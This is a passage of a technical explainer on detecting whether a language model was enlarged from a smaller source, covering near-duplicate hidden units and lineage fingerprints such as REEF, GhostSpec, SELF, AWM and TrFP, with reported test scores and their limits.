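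A network's activations can change even where its weights are frozen. Adila and colleagues compared the summed outputs of the attention heads most important for a task before and after training. With their method, the cosine similarity was 0.95 for judging scientific statements and 0.76 for translation, compared with 0.28 and 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning. But only five of the ten most important heads remained in the top ten, although the default version of the method doesn't train the attention weights. The new feed-forward units had changed the inputs to those heads. An inspector may therefore get clearer evidence of an expansion with frozen parts from the weights than from the activations.

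### Finding near-duplicates

Copied hidden units can remain recognisable after changes that would hide a low rank. Suppose training changes the incoming weights of each copy by a given fraction of their length. The resulting similarity depends on whether the changes pull the copies in opposite directions or are unrelated:

| Size of the change | Similarity, opposite changes | Similarity, unrelated changes |
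|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

If training changes each copy's weights by a fraction p of their original size, the similarity between the copies becomes (1 − p²)/(1 + p²) when the changes are opposite and 1/(1 + p²) when they are unrelated. Both formulas assume the changes are at right angles to the original weights, which is nearly true of random changes. Unrelated changes as large as the original weights would still leave a similarity of 0.5. Random directions in a layer the size of Llama 2 7B's have similarities below 0.1, so the copies could still stand out. Copies that training changes in the same way stay even more similar. Cancelling pairs are more likely to drift apart because their opposite outgoing weights cause training to push their incoming weights in opposite directions, at least at first.

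Merging near-duplicates is harder than finding them. After the training step in the first table, the copies with outgoing weights 5.07 and −2.93 together contribute 15.66 for the input (1, 1). If the inspector averages their incoming weights and adds their outgoing weights, the merged unit contributes only 15.02. If she instead weights the average by the outgoing weights, the merged unit's incoming weights are (3.16, 4.16), and it matches the pair's 15.66, as it does for any input where both copies are active. But if several units in the next layer read the pair, each generally requires a different weighted average, so one merged unit can't replace the pair for all of them.

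The inspector also has to decide which units to merge, and Farrugia-Roberts's NP-completeness proof shows why this can be hard. In a tanh network with one input, each unit is a point on a plane whose coordinates are its incoming weight and constant. If each number can change by up to ε, units can merge when their points fit into the same square with sides of 2ε. The task is to cover all the points with as few of these squares as possible.

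This is easy if the points form tight pairs that are far apart, but hard if they form long chains that can be grouped in several overlapping ways, because a choice in one place then affects the choices elsewhere. Farrugia-Roberts uses such chains to represent logical formulas. In one of his examples, 34 squares can cover 68 points because the corresponding formula has a solution. Another proof uses the outgoing weights, where the hard part is finding groups whose sums are close to zero.

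He warns against reading too much into these worst cases, since people routinely find good approximate solutions to NP-complete problems. After light training, an expanded layer will usually contain tight groups of copies, which a simple grouping method can find. His method never underestimates the smallest number of units possible within the tolerance. If it reduces a layer from 22,016 units to 11,008, a network that small exists nearby. If it fails to find a smaller layer, a better grouping might still succeed.

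A model can be close to a smaller network even if nobody expanded it. Farrugia-Roberts describes a 2021 study by Casper and colleagues, who found that ordinary trained networks had many units with weak or closely related outputs, and that removing these units had little effect on performance.

With enough training, the copies can learn such different features that no smaller network computes nearly the same function. The model then uses all its parameters, and the inspector would be right to count them, but her compute estimate would still be too high.

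## Tracing origin between models of different sizes

If an expanded model has been trained for long enough after the expansion, an inspector may find no copies inside it, but she can still compare it with its suspected source. The comparison requires a lineage fingerprint, a statistic of weights or activations that stays similar when one model derives from another. Because the expanded model is larger than its source, the fingerprint has to work across different widths or numbers of layers and stay similar through that training.

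### Centred kernel alignment

REEF, a fingerprint published in 2025, compares the residual streams of two models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual setting, in which the inspector runs both models on 200 questions and records each model's stream after layer 18, at the last token of each question. For each model, she then takes the dot product of every pair of these vectors. This gives a 200-by-200 table however wide the stream is, so she can compare models of different widths.

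REEF measures the agreement between the two tables with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain the first model's vectors, with one row per question and one column per stream coordinate, and let Y contain the second model's. The tables are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)).

Here tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries, and H subtracts each coordinate's average over the questions. The result is 1 if the centred tables are equal up to scale.

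Suppose a model of width 2 has the streams (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −2) for three questions. Both coordinates average zero, so H has no effect, and K has the rows (2, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, −2, 4). Changes to the stream affect the comparison with the original as follows:

| Change to the stream | Table of products | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates copied once | 2K | 1 |
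| Zeros added | K | 1 |
| Stream rotated | K | 1 |
| Only the second coordinate copied | Different from K | 0.988 |
| Average added as a third coordinate | Different from K | 0.988 |

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule behind the first three rows in *AWM*. If U is a rotation and c is a scale factor, then (cXU)(cXU)ᵀ = c²XXᵀ, and c² cancels in the formula. Padding with zeros leaves the products unchanged, and copying every coordinate once doubles them all, a factor that also cancels.

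Extra hidden units and attention heads don't change the residual stream, so CKA is also 1 for these expansions. Added layers shift the original ones to new positions, so the inspector should compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. Before further training, each original layer will have a CKA of 1 with its copy in the enlarged model.

### High scores between unrelated models

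A CKA close to 1 is good evidence of a shared origin only if independent models score much lower. Often they don't, partly because the standard formula inflates the score when the stream has many more coordinates than there are questions. Tang and colleagues got a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 dimensions.

Random vectors with 8,192 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each table therefore has large numbers on its diagonal, where a vector is multiplied by itself, and small ones elsewhere, so two tables look alike even when the vectors are unrelated. For n random vectors of width d, the expected CKA is about d/(d + n). With 200 vectors of width 8,192, that is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. An unbiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and corrects for the averages, reduced the score to 0.001.

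Real models remain similar after this correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models, none derived from another, and found unbiased scores from 0.61 to 0.80. REEF treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, and none of these pairs scored that low. Replacing all the weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make independent models more alike, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

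In a larger comparison with REEF's settings, Tang and colleagues added the instruction-following version of each model. With the unbiased formula, related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65, but the two groups overlapped. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-following version.

The scores of independent models also depend on the source model and the test texts. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports REEF scores of 0.25 and 0.27 for two models unrelated to Llama 2 7B, but 0.75 and 0.83 for two unrelated to Mistral-7B. According to *SELF*, seven independent models scored between 0.19 and 0.24 with Llama 2 7B on one set of questions, and between 0.59 and 0.68 on short film reviews. An inspector therefore can't apply one paper's threshold to another pair of models. She has to compare the suspected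 source with several independent models on the same texts.

### The Functional Network Fingerprint

The Functional Network Fingerprint, which *FNF* introduced in early 2026, looks for groups of stream coordinates that rise and fall together as a model reads a text. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to find brain regions that are active at the same time. It works as follows:

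1. Run both models on the same ten passages from Wikipedia and record the output of a transformer block at every token.
2. In each model, use independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their likely sources, to find 64 groups of coordinates.
3. Average the activity of each group's most important coordinates at every token. This gives a sequence with one number per token.
4. Compare every group in one model with every group in the other by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the numbers. For example, (1, 5, 3, 9) and (2, 20, 4, 70) have a correlation of 1.
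5. Average each pair's correlation over the ten passages and take the highest average as the score.

The sequences have one number per token, so the widths of the models don't matter. If a group gains an exact copy of each coordinate, its average activity stays the same. A rotation of the stream is a bigger problem because it mixes the coordinates that the method averages. The paper's disguise tests cover reordering and rescaling, where scores stayed above 0.98, but not rotation.

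The score is the best of 4,096 correlations, so even unrelated models should have some groups that match fairly well. The paper regards correlations above 0.5 as strong but doesn't treat the score as proof by itself. It reports these results, using the instruction-following versions of the Qwen models:

| Models | Relationship | CKA | Functional Network Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | Source and enlarged model | 0.32 | 0.57 |
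| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | Source and enlarged model | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | Both enlarged from Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | Two generations of a series | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Two sizes in a series | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B | Different developers | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B | Different developers | 0.91 | 0.32 |

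Mistral-11B is a community model made by deepening Mistral-7B with the method used for SOLAR. The paper concludes that its own method recognises both enlarged models and that CKA fails. CKA clearly fails on SOLAR, which scores lower than several unrelated pairs. Mistral-11B's CKA score is very high, but the highest score for an unrelated pair is nearly as high.

The new method separates both enlarged models from those of other developers, but not from models in the same series. SOLAR's score is no higher than that of the two Qwen generations and only slightly higher than that of the two sizes. A developer can train several sizes from scratch on similar data, which would make them alike without any copied weights. A score of 0.57 therefore suggests a family relationship, but the inspector needs other evidence to show that one model contains the other's weights.

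The number of groups also affects the result. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which the paper considers related, scored 0.58 with 64 groups but only 0.32 with ten, lower than the 0.38 that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B scored with 64 groups. Short texts lowered the scores too, while random tokens worked fairly well when there were enough of them.

### Singular values of attention products

Wang and colleagues' method, GhostSpec, needs no test texts. For each layer, it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, then calculates the singular values of the two products. Reordering and rescaling inside the attention block don't affect these products. To compare two layers, the inspector cuts their lists of singular values to the same length, based on their effective ranks, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and averages the squared differences.

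Plain doubling of the stream and the attention heads doesn't change this comparison. The enlarged query–key product consists of four copies of the original, each multiplied by one half. As before, this only adds zeros to the singular values. The zeros don't affect the effective rank, and the comparison ignores them. The same is true of the value–output product.

When two models differ in depth, GhostSpec matches each layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, in order. It may skip layers of the deeper model, but adds a small penalty when it does so between two matches. Suppose a two-layer model has gained an extra layer in the middle. The original second layer differs by 0.02 from the added layer and by 0 from its copy, now the third layer. With a penalty of 0.001, GhostSpec skips the added layer because 0.001 is less than 0.02. In SOLAR's initial model, skipping one block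 of 16 layers is enough to match all 32 layers of Mistral-7B in order.

Adding split, zeroed or cancelling attention heads can change the query–key product but leaves the value–output product unchanged. Both products are sums over heads, but only the value–output product follows the same sum rule as the model's output. The query–key product counts a copied head twice, and a new head with arbitrary queries and keys adds a term to it even if the head's output slice is zero. An inspector who suspects extra heads should therefore examine the value–output product separately.

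Added noise that cancels out and arbitrary weights on unused stream coordinates can also change the singular values. In that case, the inspector should first find the directions the stream uses, as described earlier, and restrict the matrices to them.

*SELF* uses only queries and keys. From each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of one query–key product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of another, and scales each list to unit length. The fingerprint therefore has the same size for every model, so the inspector can compare two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. A total below 24 counts as a match.

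Doubling the stream and the heads doesn't change the SELF fingerprint, because it only adds zeros at the bottom of each list. Adding layers can change the fingerprint, because SELF compares the first eight layers of the two models by position. SOLAR's recipe leaves those eight layers in place, but LLaMA Pro's first added layer is the fifth, so only four of the eight comparisons pair a layer with its original.

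The fingerprint uses queries and keys because they separated related from unrelated models better than values and outputs did. This choice suits fine-tuned models, but it also lets added heads disturb the whole fingerprint.

### Matching stream coordinates

In AWM, the inspector first estimates which stream coordinates correspond in the two models. Using the tokens that both vocabularies contain, she compares every column of one token table with every column of the other. She pairs the columns to maximize their total similarity, ignoring signs, and records which pairs have opposite signs. She then uses this pairing to line up the query and key matrices, compares them with unbiased CKA and averages the results. If the models have different numbers of layers, she pairs the layers in a similar way.

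Suppose a developer doubles the width of the stream by plain copying. Each column of the original token table then has two perfect matches, and the method can use either. If the inspector drops the unpaired coordinates, the query and key matrices differ from the originals only by copying and scale, which don't affect CKA.

The pairing is less reliable if the developer has rotated the stream, because a column of the token table may then have no counterpart in the other model. A developer can do this by first moving RMSNorm's learned gains into the matrices that read the stream, as Ashkboos and colleagues did in SliceGPT. Zeng and colleagues argue that general rotations can't pass through RMSNorm because the gains act on individual coordinates, but that objection doesn't apply once the gains have been moved.

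An inspector could avoid this problem by applying CKA directly to the two token tables, with one row per shared token. By Zeng and colleagues' theorem, the rotation then doesn't change the score, and neither does doubling the stream or padding it with zeros. She would still have to measure how high the token tables of independent models score against each other.

In its published tests, AWM clearly separated related models from independent ones. The highest score among 90 independent pairs was 1.5 out of 100. Eight models derived from Llama 2 7B scored between 96.8 and 99.99. In a wider test, the method distinguished all 60 derived pairs from the independent ones, including one whose derived model was trained on 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

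None of these 60 pairs matches an ordinary model with a deeper or wider version of it. The closest cases are ten conversions into mixture-of-experts models, which mainly change the feed-forward blocks, and ten pruned models, from which developers had removed layers or units. The results for pruned models are encouraging because those comparisons also involve unequal dimensions. But a pruned model contains only parts of its source, while an expanded one may contain new parts that have learned something else.

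### Trajectories through the layers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed TrFP, a fingerprint based on how the stream changes from layer to layer. It records how strongly each layer updates the stream, how updates differ between neighbouring layers and how far the stream has moved from its starting point. Independent models can have similar streams at the same depth but reach them in different ways.

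Relative measurements of this kind don't depend on width. If the stream goes from (3, 1) to (3, 3), the update has length 2, which is 63 per cent of the starting vector's length. Repeating the entries of both vectors to double the width makes the update 2.83 long and the starting vector 4.47 long, so the ratio is still 63 per cent. An identity layer adds a step that doesn't change the stream, so the inspector can leave it out. A repeated layer is harder because it does change the stream.

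Tang and colleagues list fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits), model merging, reordering and deliberate attacks among their tests. They don't list expansion, so their main results can't show whether TrFP would recognise a model such as SOLAR.

### Results on enlarged models

The methods differ in how they handle unequal dimensions and in which changes of size researchers have tested:

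| Method | Different widths | Different depths | Tests involving a change of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Compares products between texts | Compares chosen layers | Pruning, and enlarged Mistral models |
| Functional Network Fingerprint | Compares activity per token | Compares block outputs | SOLAR, Mistral-11B and pruning |
| GhostSpec | Cuts singular values to a common length | Aligns layers in order | An enlarged Mistral model, mixtures of experts and pruning |
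| AWM | Pairs coordinates | Pairs layers | Mixtures of experts and pruning |
| SELF | Uses the 256 largest values | Uses the first eight layers | Pruning |
| TrFP | Describes changes in the stream | Follows the stream through the layers | Pruning |

The enlarged Mistral model in the GhostSpec tests is Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B. The next table compares its scores with those of two independent models:

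| Model compared with Mistral-7B | REEF | GhostSpec, squared differences | GhostSpec, trend across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B | 0.850 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.747 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

The last column shows scores from a simpler version of GhostSpec that averages each layer's singular values and compares how these averages change with depth. Both versions separate the enlarged model from the independent ones, while REEF barely does. In the squared-difference version, the enlarged model scores 0.976 against Mistral-7B. Llama 2 7B gets the same score against a reordered copy of itself, so the enlarged model is about as close to Mistral-7B as the score can show.

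But this may not have been a difficult case. An older method that compares the directions of the raw weights scored 0.90 for Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B and 0 for the two independent models, so most of the original weights were apparently still recognisable.

GhostSpec also gives some independent models fairly high scores. Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different developers, score 0.78. That is well below the score of the enlarged Mistral but not far below the 0.89 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that really was pruned from Llama 2 7B. Wang and colleagues also chose the threshold for each method to give the best result on their 55 test pairs, so the reported F1 score of 0.987 is likely to be somewhat optimistic. (F1 combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of related pairs found.)

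SOLAR and Mistral-11B are deeper than Mistral-7B but not wider, and the expansions that Wang and colleagues describe add layers or experts. These tests therefore don't show how well any of the methods recognises a model that was trained further after its residual stream was widened. The algebra shows which comparisons still work before that further training, but the best available evidence for what works afterwards comes from fine-tuned models of unchanged width and from pruned models.

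### Models that someone has tried to disguise

SOLAR's developers enlarged Mistral-7B openly, but a developer who wants to hide a model's origin could combine enlargement with other changes. The Functional Network Fingerprint and GhostSpec both recognised reordered and rescaled models, but those models were their original size. High scores for openly enlarged models and for disguised models of unchanged size don't guarantee a high score for a model that is both enlarged and disguised.

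Two of the papers also tested deliberate attempts to change a fingerprint by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found it hard to change the singular values of a small Llama model much without harming its performance. In *SELF*, the distance from Llama 2 7B stayed below 17, well within the threshold, even when fine-tuning had badly damaged the model.

These results don't apply to exact expansions, which can alter a query–key product without reducing performance. An inspector should therefore remove as many redundant heads and layers as possible before calculating a fingerprint. More generally, deliberate attacks defeated ten fingerprinting schemes in a 2025 study.

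The person who claims that a model was copied can also mislead an inspector. *SELF* describes an attack on HuRef, an older fingerprint that uses both weights and input text. The researchers found inputs that raised the similarity between Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28 to 95 per cent, without changing either model. If a method needs input text, the inspector should choose it herself before seeing any scores. GhostSpec, AWM and SELF avoid this problem because they use only the weights.

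### What a match proves

A reliable match shows that two models share an origin, meaning that at least some of their weights go back to the same training run. It doesn't show which model came first. On the Functional Network Fingerprint, SOLAR and Mistral-11B resemble each other more than either resembles Mistral-7B, although neither was made from the other. A large model and a small one can also match because someone pruned the large one to make the small one. The inspector needs release dates, training records or traces of added units to tell these cases apart.

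A match doesn't measure the original's size either. GhostSpec gives high scores to models smaller than Llama 2 7B, the same size or larger. If the match leads the inspector to a public model, she can look up its size, but that figure comes from the model's developer and its weight file. The public model could itself be an expanded version of a smaller one.

The strength of a match is also a poor guide to how much training followed, and so to how much compute was used. In the *FNF* tests, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2 on 370 million tokens scored 0.60 with Llama 2's chat version, while one trained on 700 billion tokens scored 0.83.

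A company that wants to exaggerate the size of its own training run can expand a model it has never released, which leaves the inspector with no source model for comparison. Finding no match among public models would correctly suggest that the company trained the weights itself. To detect the expansion, she would have to look for redundancy inside the file.
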